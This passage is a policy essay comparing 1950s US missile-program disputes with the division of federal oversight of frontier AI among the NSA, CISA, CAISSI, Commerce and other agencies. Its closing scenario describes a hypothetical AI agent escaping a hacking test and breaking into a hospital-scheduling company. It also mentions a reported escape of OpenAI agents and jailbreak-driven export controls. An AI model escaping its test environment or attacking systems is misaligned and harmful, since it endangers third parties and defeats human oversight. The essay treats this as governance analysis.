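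The amendments also gave the Secretary more control over money, through a comptroller who supervised the services' budgets. The Army history describes this control as seriously limited, because the Secretary still gave each service its funds in bulk and each divided them by its own priorities. Work that one service did for another suffered, most notably when the Air Force couldn't provide the Army with transport aircraft. A ruling on which service must do a job has less effect if that service can underfund it.

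For missiles, the government also tried regular reviews. Johnson approved the Chiefs' list of projects in March 1950 on the condition that a group drawn from all three departments would advise the Chiefs every 90 days on which missiles the services needed. The Chiefs planned to begin their first annual review of the whole program around 1 September. By then the Korean War had started, and the government soon put one man in charge of speeding up missile production.

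He was K. T. Keller, the head of the car maker Chrysler. *Time's Missiles Away* describes him as a production man with little patience for visionary plans, and credits his drive with getting four missiles to the forces, including Nike and Corporal. His support may help explain why Corporal survived after the Chiefs had marked it "Discontinue". Critics complained that Keller filled the inventory with mediocre weapons. According to the article, this was unavoidable, and his program created the factories and experience that later missiles needed. But Keller didn't settle who should own long-range missiles, and the Army was still pressing the argument in 1953.

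An office that exists because one Secretary of Defense wanted it may not outlast him. Charles Wilson abolished Keller's office and returned its work to the service secretaries. William Holaday later became another missile assistant, and Time reported that he received orders increasing his authority after six months. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* (1964) calls the succession of czars, committees and special assistants "a literal parade through the Pentagon". It quotes a House subcommittee that in 1959 found "an air of improvisation" about them. The subcommittee attributed this partly to changing needs and partly to each new Secretary's idea of his job, since some wanted to "crack the whip" and others preferred to leave the services alone.

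In 1953 President Eisenhower gave the Secretary of Defense more power. His reorganization plan abolished the Research and Development Board, a committee on which each service had two members, and gave its work to the Secretary. The first principle listed in the revised Key West paper then ruled out any function "independent of the direction, authority, and control" of the Secretary.

Giving the Secretary of Defense more authority didn't necessarily produce faster decisions. He was entitled to settle questions about the missile program, but they reached him too slowly. By 1955 the Air Force's ballistic missile plans needed separate reviews by five assistant secretaries and the Bureau of the Budget, and securing money for a new building could take 18 months. A committee under Hyde Gillette, an Air Force budget official, recommended replacing the separate reviews with a single committee under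 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and Secretary Wilson agreed that November.

The Department of Defense Reorganization Act of August 1958 set out three procedures, depending on how much a change would affect a service:

- The Secretary could assign or reassign the development and use of new weapons by himself.
- To transfer another function that the law had established, he had to report to Congress and normally wait 30 days.
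- If the change affected a major combat function and an armed services committee formally objected, either House could block it by passing a resolution within another 40 days.

The President could move any of these functions without waiting during a war or an imminent threat of one. The act also created a Director of Defense Research and Engineering to supervise all military research. Wilson had already assigned missiles by memorandum in 1956, but the act gave his successors clear legal authority to do so.

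### How the missile line moved after 1956

Wilson's 200-mile limit didn't stop the Army's work on longer-range missiles for long. On 31 October 1956, less than four weeks before his memorandum, the Army's research chief had asked for a study of a new ballistic missile, according to *FAS's Pershing 1*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists. The Army wanted a range of roughly 500 to 750 nautical miles (575 to 860 miles). The memorandum allowed limited feasibility studies beyond 200 miles, so the Army could keep studying such a missile while the ban was in force.

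Parsch (2002), in *Martin Marietta M14/MGM-31 Pershing*, writes that the studies had shown by 1957 that the missile would work. Parsch dates the end of the 200-mile limit to that year, while Lethbridge puts it in 1958. Either way, the limit no longer mattered by 7 January 1958, a little over 13 months after Wilson's memorandum, when the Secretary of Defense approved the Chiefs' recommendation that the Army develop a solid-fuel replacement for its Redstone missile. The replacement became Pershing, which first flew in February 1960. According to *CSIS's Pershing 1*, a page by a Washington think tank, it was meant to hit important targets in Warsaw Pact countries from bases in NATO countries, so the Army had in effect regained part of the deep battlefield that Wilson had denied it.

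Wilson had left office by then, and the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik. Both events probably made the government more willing to let the Army try. The limit was set only by a memorandum, so changing it required no vote in Congress or new agreement with the Air Force. This was useful if Pershing was a good idea, but it also gave the Army a reason to treat any ruling against it as temporary.

A later Secretary handled exploratory work more carefully when he divided the development of space systems. Each service could still carry out feasibility studies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Organizing for the Space Age*, but the Director of Defense Research and Engineering would review them, and none could become a defence project without the Secretary's approval.

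The next firm limit on the range of the Army's missiles came from outside the Pentagon. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres (about 310 to 3,400 miles). The ban covered the Pershing, and American contractors destroyed the last missiles of one version, the Pershing 1a, in July 1989. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

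The Army has since developed the Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon, also called Dark Eagle, which shares its missile with a Navy program. Its reported range is more than 1,700 miles, over eight times Wilson's limit and somewhat longer than that of Jupiter, which Wilson barred the Army from operating. It carries a conventional warhead, so it isn't a direct successor to Jupiter. The old argument still returned in 2021, when General Timothy Ray, who commanded the Air Force's bombers and ICBMs, publicly called the Army's plans for long-range missiles stupid. The Secretary could decide which service got a missile, but the services have not accepted any decision so far as final.

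### Private companies and separate laws

Wilson could act by memorandum because the people he instructed worked for him. The missiles belonged to the government, and his department paid for them. The Army couldn't take the Air Force to court over Jupiter. A contractor might lose business when a program moved, but it had no right to stop the move.

Frontier models belong to the companies that develop them. An agency needs a law that allows it to give OpenAI an order, and OpenAI can challenge in court whether the law does. The agencies also get their powers from different laws. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate a medical device, the FTC can act against deceptive claims, and the Commerce Department can restrict exports. None of them can lend its legal powers to another agency just because that agency has better AI experts.

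It was already far easier in the missile years for the President to rearrange his own armed forces than to take control of a private company, even in wartime. In April 1948 President Truman approved the Key West paper with a two-sentence letter. In April 1952, during the Korean War, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steel companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman this power.

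Courts also affect the boundaries between agencies. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges have decided for themselves what an unclear law means. Before that, they often deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation. Suppose the FDA and the CPSC agreed in writing that the FDA would handle robots that fetch medicine. A robot maker could still argue in court that its product wasn't a medical device, and the agreement wouldn't bind the judge.

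Another difference is that no state could claim a share of the missile program, whereas California can sue OpenAI whether or not the White House approves. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The department can ask a court to strike down a law like California's SB 53, but it can't cancel the law on its own.

Under the Key West definition of coordination, disputes within the federal government would fairly clearly go to the next higher authority over the agencies involved. For the NSA, CISA and the Treasury, that is the President, because the NSA answers to the Secretary of Defense, CISA to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the Treasury to its own Secretary. A 1979 executive order encourages agencies to take their legal disputes to the Attorney General, including disputes about which of them has jurisdiction.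 That could settle whether the FDA or the CPSC may regulate a robot. It would help less if the NSA and Treasury disagreed about how well a model has to hack before it counts as a covered frontier model, since that isn't mainly a question of law.

### What a president can change by order

The President can still change much without Congress, because many federal AI tasks exist only through his own orders. The table shows how general rules of American administrative law apply to examples of possible changes, though a court could decide an individual case differently.

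| Proposed change | Is an order enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Move the cyber benchmark from the NSA to CAISSI | Yes | The June 2026 order created the task |
| Set a deadline for agencies to refer disputes to the White House | Yes, for agencies the President directs | It concerns how his subordinates work |
| Give the FDA's power over medical devices to another agency | No | A law gives that power to health officials |
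| Abolish CISA | No | Congress created it by law |
| Make every developer submit models before release | Not without a law that supports it | The order would bind private companies |
| Give a new testing office a permanent budget | No | Congress decides on spending |
| Cancel California's SB 53 | No | That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling |

Some laws give a power to the President personally, and he can usually choose which official uses it. Eisenhower could go further in 1953 because a 1949 law let a president send Congress a plan for reorganizing the government, which took effect unless Congress disapproved it. Congress let this authority lapse in 1984. If it revived something similar for AI, it couldn't copy the 1958 rule that let one House block a change, because the Supreme Court ruled against such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983.

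The FTC and the CPSC are a special case because Congress set them up as independent commissions and limited the President's power to dismiss their members. In 2025, in *Trump v. Boyle* and *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let Trump keep three CPSC commissioners and one FTC commissioner out of office while they challenged their dismissals. That December, it heard arguments in *Slaughter* on whether Congress may limit the President's power to dismiss FTC commissioners.

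A president who can dismiss commissioners at will has a much better chance of settling a dispute between the FTC and another agency. He could press the FTC to investigate an AI company or to leave the case to the other agency. But he couldn't give a commission new powers. The CPSC, for example, would still have authority only over consumer products, even if its members did whatever he asked.

### The export-control order against Anthropic

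On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used one of these existing powers to order Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bureau was concerned that a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, could let people use the models for hacking. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train one.

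The order covered foreigners both in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers.

The likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the bureau's main source of authority. Under the bureau's rules, giving a foreign national controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, which would explain why the order reached Anthropic's staff. It is less clear that the rules cover ordinary customers, who send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back but never receive the model. The bureau's earlier guidance on cloud computing had generally not treated the remote use of software as an export.

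Anthropic would have had trouble getting a court to resolve this quickly. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond the act, but it can't claim that the agency acted arbitrarily, which is one of the main protections a regulated company normally has. That makes export controls attractive to a government that wants to act quickly.

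*Transformer's Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to stop everyone from using Fable 5 and chose export controls as the means. There is some evidence for this. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. This reasoning applies to American hackers as much as to foreign ones.

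The best defence of the order is that it was quick and reversible. If someone had found a way around the safeguards, criminals might have used the models against banks or power companies while officials looked for a more suitable law. Unlike customers' loss of access, a successful attack couldn't have been undone. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, accept that a model this good at hacking could give a hostile actor real advantages if its safeguards failed. The government reversed the decision, and both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order, close to the few weeks the official had predicted.

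Critics objected mainly to how the government made the decision. Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, and notes that Anthropic had argued for a power to block unsafe releases, but it calls this order "entirely arbitrary". The government had set no public threshold and had apparently acted on a report from Amazon, without a formal test of its own. Amazon invests in Anthropic and develops competing models, so its report needed an independent check. Transformer adds that the administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic, which made it hard to tell whether safety was the real motive. The government could have answered that suspicion more easily if it had published a threshold and had CAISSI test the model.

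Graylin and Rosenwasser emphasize the damage to trust. They argue that if Washington can switch off an American model overnight, foreign governments and businesses have a reason to choose models they can run themselves, many of which are Chinese. Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They present the release of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 the next day as a response to the order. The advertising may have been a response, but the model's training must have begun well before the order. They also cite OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models, where the share of Chinese open models rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before the order in June. The basic argument is still plausible, since a customer who has lost a service without warning will probably want a backup.

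They also argue that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the leading laboratories' engineers, because up to 70 percent of their technical staff are foreign-born. That figure overstates the problem, because many people born abroad have become American citizens. But even if the ban locked out far fewer engineers, they could include the people best able to fix the jailbreak.

The executive order Trump signed ten days earlier gave the bureau no role, and it left the NSA, Treasury and CISA with no power over a company that refused a request. The bureau had less expertise than those agencies in judging hacking ability, but it could issue a binding order. When a voluntary system has no enforcement power, a serious dispute with a company is likely to move to an agency that does, whatever the written division of tasks.

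### Who could play the Secretary's part?

By 1958 the Secretary of Defense could assign new weapons to the services, overrule them, influence their budgets and get technical advice from outside the services. For AI, different officials hold parts of this authority.

Only the President can give instructions to all the departments involved. But a president can't spend much time on whether a test was difficult enough, so somebody on his staff would have to decide which disputes reach him. Eisenhower had decades of military experience and still relied on Wilson's assurance that two IRBM programs wouldn't interfere with each other.

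The National Cyber Director, whose office helped draft the June order, may be the nearest current equivalent. The position resembles Forrestal's in 1947, in that the Director has a small staff and is supposed to coordinate departments with their own leaders and much larger budgets. Congress created the office in 2021. The Director can review agencies' cybersecurity spending plans but cannot command the NSA, and a dispute over biological risks would be largely outside the office's responsibilities.

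The White House budget office has some of the power that the comptroller gave the Secretary of Defense. It can ask why two agencies both want money for the same test, or why an agency has requested no money for a task it was eager to receive. It covers biology as well as hacking. But few of its staff could judge a technical disagreement about a model, so it would need an advisory body like the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group.

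The Commerce Secretary already supervises both CAISSI, which tests models, and the bureau that issued the June order, and so had the authority to ask CAISSI for an assessment before the bureau acted. Transformer's account suggests that no formal test came first. A common superior makes cooperation possible, but the missile services had one for years and often still needed explicit instructions to cooperate.

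A president could quickly create a White House coordinator for AI by order. Keller's office was also set up quickly, and Wilson abolished it just as easily. Congress could make the position more durable and give its holder authority over some agencies' AI budgets. Congress took two years to strengthen Forrestal's office and another nine to pass the 1958 act, even though the services all belonged to the same establishment. An official who had to overrule the Treasury and the Defense Department would probably meet stronger resistance.

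Many disputes wouldn't need anyone so senior. When Forrestal merged most of the Navy's and the Air Force's transport flights into one service in May 1948, he put the Air Force in command and set up a board with one member from each department. A department could complain to the board about poor service or unfair treatment, and the board would recommend a solution. Agencies that share an AI test facility could use a similar board to settle who gets the computers first.

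The Key West rule on coordination required the services to refer their disputes upward but set no deadline for doing so. That omission would matter more for AI, because the June order gives the NSA and CISA 30 days with a new model. If they spent three weeks disagreeing about a test result, most of that time would be gone before anyone senior heard about it. The President could amend the order so that it requires them to refer a disagreement within a few days and names the official who decides.

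## A single agency, a lead agency or a written division of tasks

A deadline and a named official would help to settle disputes, but they don't determine how many agencies should share the work. On 3 August 2026 five senators asked the administration which agencies evaluate the risks of AI models and which decide to restrict them, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). Congress could give all of this work to one agency, choose a lead agency to coordinate the others without taking over their powers, or keep several agencies and write down what each does.

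### The Soviet missile service

The Soviet Union put its long-range missiles under a single service. In December 1959 it created the Strategic Rocket Forces, equal in rank to the ground forces, the navy, the air force and the air defence force. The new service took over land-based missiles with ranges above about 1,000 kilometres (620 miles). As a result, neither the Soviet artillery nor the Soviet air force controlled the kind of missile that the US Army and Air Force had been fighting over.

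Creating a separate missile service probably prevented the Soviet Union from neglecting missiles the way the US Air Force neglected Atlas, since the careers of the new service's officers depended on them. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, but that lead came mainly from a decision about how much to spend, which Soviet leaders could have made under another arrangement.

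The Soviet Union still had to divide missiles between services after it created a single missile service. The ground forces kept shorter-range missiles, the navy kept submarine missiles, and the air defence force kept anti-aircraft missiles. Duplication also continued, because rival design bureaus still built the missiles. In the late 1960s two of them, under Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomei, fought so bitterly over the next ICBM that people in the industry called it a small civil war. The leadership ended the dispute in 1969 by approving both missiles, much as the US government had done with Thor and Jupiter.

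The service's first commander, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, also headed the commission that supervised tests of the R-16, an ICBM that his own forces were waiting to receive. In October 1960 he was under pressure to fly it before the anniversary of the revolution, and he let engineers work on the rocket while it stood fuelled on its pad. A second-stage engine fired, killing Nedelin and dozens of others. The man with the most authority at the site was also the one who most wanted the missile, although an independent safety official might not have been able to stop a marshal in that political system.

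### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

The closest American proposal to a single agency is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to send the department their plans before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a cabinet-level agency that monitors frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". The department would thus evaluate models, write the rules and restrict releases, which are three of the four jobs in overseeing a model.

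The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most areas, and pause work on other advanced systems. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) puts the threshold for the pause at 10²⁵ operations of training compute, which the European Union uses as the threshold for a lighter set of duties. The pause would begin immediately and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

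The bill covers far more risks than the June executive order. It lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the abilities to hack into computers, help design biological weapons, deceive people and speed up AI research. A model that was good at virology but poor at hacking would plainly fall within the department's remit.

But the list may cover too much. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits. In their press release, the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. If they are right, existing frontier models would be illegal, and it is hard to see which ones the department could charter. Some supporters may want that result, but the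 regulator would be enforcing a ban on nearly all frontier models instead of judging which are safe enough.

The condition for ending the pause also makes hiring very important. The Department of Homeland Security opened in 2003 mostly by combining 22 existing agencies, and it still took years to build working management systems. A Department of AI would have few existing offices to absorb. Its best recruits might come from CAISSI (as CAISI is now called), the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories, and losing them would weaken those bodies while the new department was learning its job. The department would still need the NSA's secret knowledge of how attackers work, so it would have to coordinate with the NSA anyway.

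Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would restrict only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract some Republicans.

### Three proposals for a lead agency

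OpenAI published a plan for a stronger CAISI in early June 2026. Khan (2026) reprints it with a critical commentary in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy group. Under the plan, CAISI's director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet official. Defence, intelligence and scientific agencies would lend CAISI staff and secret data but keep their own powers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before releasing them to the public.

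CAISI could recommend safeguards, but it couldn't require them or block a model. The developer would have to disclose CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan calls this a gate that binds only as far as CAISI has the capacity to keep up. The busier the evaluators are, the more models are released unexamined. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, by contrast, companies must wait if the department falls behind. Letting companies benefit from a missed deadline gives them a reason to send their files late or lobby for a small CAISI. But if companies have to wait, the department has little reason to hurry, even if its slow hiring halts the industry. Khan suggests a limited extension when the evaluator runs late, which seems better than either rule.

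OpenAI would be one of the companies under evaluation, so its preference for an agency without a veto is unsurprising. It also argues on principle that elected governments should avoid putting a single gatekeeper between a company and the public. Khan accepts this as a legitimate value but notes that disclosure and later lawsuits cannot undo a catastrophe. Anthropic is subject to the same commercial pressures, but eight days later it proposed testing on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration, with a government power to block or reverse a release.

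Khan's other main worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. CAISI would develop its measurements with the developers and hire people who had worked for them. Some of this is unavoidable, since few others have the skills. Khan therefore wants published methods, outside validation and final authorship by the government, along with rules that keep former employees away from their old firms' models. She also doubts that CAISI needs to certify private assessors, as OpenAI suggests, because there are only about five frontier developers and the government could do the assessments itself.

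The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make the Energy Department responsible for evaluating AI models and require it to set up a testing program within 90 days. Congress Docket, a guide to legislation, gives the threshold for coverage as more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, which the Energy Secretary could change by a rule that Congress approves. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

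Under the bill, a developer that had supplied everything the department asked for could still deploy a model that did badly in the tests. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless calls the bill regulation in practice, because developers must provide information and face a penalty for refusing. It also notes that the bill includes no new money. A department with large existing programs might then neglect the tests, unless having to report to Congress every year kept its attention on them.

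The Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, update it every year, and consider whether to create a new agency. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill is therefore partly an experiment in how to organize oversight. It went to the Senate commerce committee in September 2025 and seems to have made no progress since, although a summary from Sen. Blackburn's office shows an Energy Department program with the same name in a broader technology proposal.

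The third proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, came from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft rather than introducing it as a bill. According to Spencer Fane, it would require public reports from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, require independent checks of those reports, and protect whistleblowers. It would also override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years. Khan reads the draft as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI.

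Obernolte had another draft by 22 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It proposes federal oversight of both development and deployment, and its bill number and committee are still blank.

If Congress overrode state laws too early, it could leave a gap in oversight. California's SB 53 already applies, but Khan expects the measurements that OpenAI's plan relies on to take years. A safer law would keep each state rule in force until the federal body had published a standard to replace it.

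### Models and systems in the European Union

The European Union has a written division of tasks in force. Under its AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the products that companies build with models. If a German bank used GPT-6.2 Astra to judge loan applications, the AI Office would check whether OpenAI met its duties for the model, and a German supervisor would check the bank's lending system.

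This arrangement handles decisions about a whole model fairly well. One body can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The national bodies don't need to understand how the developer trained the model. A national body that can't get information it needs about the underlying model can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

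It is hard to separate the model from the system when one company makes both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to put many such systems solely under the AI Office. The resulting amendment of 2026, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, widened the office's role. It left national authorities responsible in areas where they have the most experience or the most at stake, such as law enforcement, border control and banking.

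Several countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, so the act had assigned some tasks before anyone was in place to do them. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how well the division works. When national authorities disagree about a dangerous system, the Commission normally has six months to decide, which may be reasonable for a hiring tool but is far too long for a model that can break into hospital networks. The act also excludes AI used solely for defence or national security, so it doesn't show how to handle an agency like the NSA, which both tests and uses models.

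### Weighing the designs

The table compares the designs by inference from these proposals and from how the missile services behaved.

| | Single agency | Lead agency | Written division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Has to recruit its own specialists | Borrows specialists, whose employers can recall them | Leaves specialists where they are, but each agency needs some AI skill |
| Speed | Slow to create, then quick to decide | Quick to create, but waits for help from others | Quick for listed tasks, slow for disputed ones |
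| Accountability | One head answers for everything | The lead may take the blame for other agencies' delays | Clear for listed tasks, easy to evade for the rest |
| Capture by industry | One target for lobbying | Depends on companies for access and methods | Several targets, but companies can seek out the mildest |
| Coverage of gaps | New risks have an owner, who may neglect them | The lead can notice a gap but may lack power to fill it | Any risk missing from the list may go unowned |

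Congress can't instantly create a single agency and staff it well, and the NSA, CISA and Treasury are already at work. If Congress could, the case for a single agency would be strong, particularly for decisions about releasing a whole model. A lead agency would require less of Congress, but the OpenAI and Hawley-Blumenthal versions still need a law to make developers take part. The President could issue most of a written division of tasks alone, within the limits on what he can reassign by order. A written division is therefore the most practical design for the next year or so, even for someone who would eventually prefer a department.

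### Tools for agencies that share a subject

In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argue that Congress often gives several agencies power over one subject, and that improving coordination is often more realistic than merging them, which is politically difficult and can sacrifice useful expertise. They examine tools for coordination such as duties to consult, written agreements, jointly issued rules and direction from the White House.

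A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement between agencies about who will do what. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and OSHA have long used one to divide the work when both agencies oversee the same nuclear plants. The commission handles radiation and other hazards that could affect the safety of nuclear material, while OSHA handles ordinary dangers to workers, such as falls. But courts usually don't enforce these memoranda, so agencies can ignore or abandon them. Freeman and Rossi also found that nobody systematically tracked how well such agreements worked.

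A joint rule is firmer. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal highway safety agency issued one for new cars. The first had power over greenhouse gases and the second over fuel economy, and a carmaker changes both by redesigning the same engine. Each agency used its own legal authority, but manufacturers got compatible standards. The CPSC and the FDA could do something similar for household robots that handle medicine. A joint rule usually takes many months to write because the public has a right to comment, so it suits requirements that will last, while a list of which federal office answers a developer's call can be much less formal.

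### A one-page functions paper

The following draft applies the Key West categories of primary and collateral functions to frontier AI. It is an illustration that no agency or legislator has proposed. It includes a White House AI coordinator, a post the President would have to create.

| Task | Primary function | Collateral function |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate hacking ability | NSA | CAISSI, CISA |
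| Evaluate help with biological or chemical weapons | Energy Department | CAISSI, Health and Human Services |
| Evaluate loss of control and keep a register of tests and incidents | CAISSI | NSA, Energy Department |
| Set thresholds | CAISSI | The other evaluating agencies |
| Ask a developer to delay or limit a release | White House AI coordinator | CAISSI, CISA |
| Warn likely victims and get software flaws fixed | CISA | Treasury, NSA |
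| Investigate intrusions | FBI | CISA |
| Oversee products in a regulated field | The existing regulator | CAISSI |

1. These functions apply to every frontier AI model, including one that its developer uses only internally. They give agencies no new legal power over companies.
2. An agency may not use a collateral function to justify new staff or facilities. It must name an office for each primary function and report every six months what that office did and spent.
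3. CAISSI publishes each threshold, but not the test questions, before testing begins.
4. The Energy Department hosts a secure test facility. Agencies bring their own tests and get equal access. Nobody may use a test copy of a model for operations, and the host deletes it afterwards.
5. Agencies that disagree must refer the dispute to the coordinator within three days. The coordinator decides within five more. Until then, the view of the agency with the primary function stands.
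6. CAISSI acts first on any risk that the table omits, until the coordinator assigns it.
7. The division expires on 31 December 2027 unless the President renews it after a review.

The NSA would run the hacking tests but would no longer decide which results count as dangerous, because it may want to use the same models. CAISSI would still set the threshold for its own tests of loss of control, a problem that publishing the threshold before testing would limit but not remove. The division of tasks would expire well before the seven years allowed in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because a table of tasks is easy to revise and the 200-mile missile limit lasted only about two years.

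### A model that crosses a cyber threshold

Suppose a developer shares a new model on 1 March, 30 days before it plans to give the model to trusted partners. CAISSI has published a threshold of five break-ins in ten attempts on a standard set of test networks. The NSA tests the model with its safeguards off and reports on 10 March that the model broke in seven times. CAISSI repeats the test with the safeguards on, and the model breaks in twice.

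The agencies agree on the measurements but not on which measurement the threshold applies to. The draft doesn't settle this, but it sends the question to the coordinator by 13 March and requires an answer by 18 March. If the coordinator sides with the NSA, then CISA and Treasury have almost two weeks to get the most serious flaws fixed before the partners receive the model. At the next review, CAISI could add the missing words about safeguards.

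The draft has no provision for a developer that refuses to wait. The coordinator can ask for a delay but can't order one. Commerce might then use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June. Spencer Fane reports that when Commerce lifted those controls, it kept the right to impose them again without defining when it would do so. The most important decision would therefore return to Commerce, which the table doesn't mention, under a law that wasn't written for this purpose. The President could require the Commerce Secretary to consult the coordinator and wait for CAISSI's results except in an emergency. That would improve the decision, but the developer still wouldn't know in advance what conduct could trigger an order.

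The timetable would not work if a developer published an open model without telling anyone first. The agencies could still evaluate the model and warn likely victims, but nobody could recall the copies.

### A model that helps with pathogens

Suppose another model does poorly at hacking but gives unusually clear advice on making a biological virus spread more easily. The June order's cyber threshold would probably not cover this model, but the draft assigns its evaluation to the Energy Department, which must name an office for the work and account for its spending. The department could still neglect the work, but this would become apparent within six months.

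It is difficult to measure how much danger a model adds because textbooks and search engines also give advice. A good test might compare how well inexperienced people do related but harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. That could take longer than 30 days. Written questions would be quicker, but a model may answer them correctly and still be unable to guide a beginner through the work. The draft assigns responsibility for this problem and provides a facility, but it does not speed up the science.

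The agencies might also want different things. Health and Human Services could argue that vaccine researchers need the model immediately, while the Energy Department wants everyone to wait. Limiting access to approved laboratories might satisfy both. If they couldn't agree, the coordinator would have to decide within five days, and the draft gives no rule for weighing a faster vaccine against a small chance of a pandemic. The Joint Chiefs' 1949 policy on new weapons had at least a general test, the contribution to the whole war effort. A similar clause could require the coordinator to count benefits outside the evaluating agency's field, though it wouldn't settle how much weight to give them.

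Some of the best protection has little to do with the model. Someone who wants to build a virus may need to order pieces of DNA, and the companies that make them can check the order and the customer. The table covers only AI models, so it leaves these companies out. Rule 6 sends this gap to CAISSI, which has no authority over DNA suppliers and probably few people who understand their business. CAISSI could tell the coordinator about the gap, but a division of work on AI isn't the right way to fill it.

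### An agent that leaves its test environment

In the last case, a developer is running a hacking test on an unreleased model. Overnight, an AI agent gets onto the internet and breaks into the computer systems of a company that schedules hospital appointments. The company calls the FBI at six in the morning without knowing where the attack came from.

The draft assigns each part of the response to an agency. The FBI investigates, CISA helps the victim and warns similar companies, and CAISSI searches its register for tests that could have caused the attack. If the developer had registered its test, CAISSI could alert it far sooner than OpenAI learned of its agents' escape in July. But the register is voluntary because Rule 1 gives agencies no new power over companies, and a developer with something to hide would be among the least likely to sign up.

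A second weakness appears an hour later, when the FBI wants the victim's servers preserved as evidence and CISA wants the stolen passwords changed at once. Under Rule 5 the view of the agency with the primary function stands, but both agencies have a primary function, the FBI for investigation and CISA for repair. Each could quote the table in its own favour, as the services did with the conflicting texts of 1947. Eight days is also too long to wait when patients can't book appointments. An emergency rule would have to let CISA stop immediate harm first, require it to preserve what evidence it could, and give the coordinator only hours to settle any remaining dispute.

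Someone then has to decide whether the developer may run the test again. CAISSI can recommend better controls, but it can't require them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would help the government get the facts, because it applies to companies as soon as they take steps towards training an advanced model and makes them hand over information the program needs. But it doesn't mention a power to halt an unsafe test. The department proposed in the Sanders-Casar bill could presumably write rules for such tests, but the bill's ban on hacking ability would probably have made the model illegal already.

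A much shorter law could deal with this case. It would require developers to register their most hazardous tests and report escapes, and it would let one agency suspend a test until the developer had repaired its controls. CAISSI would be the natural choice under the draft, provided that Congress also funded enough staff to take reports outside office hours.
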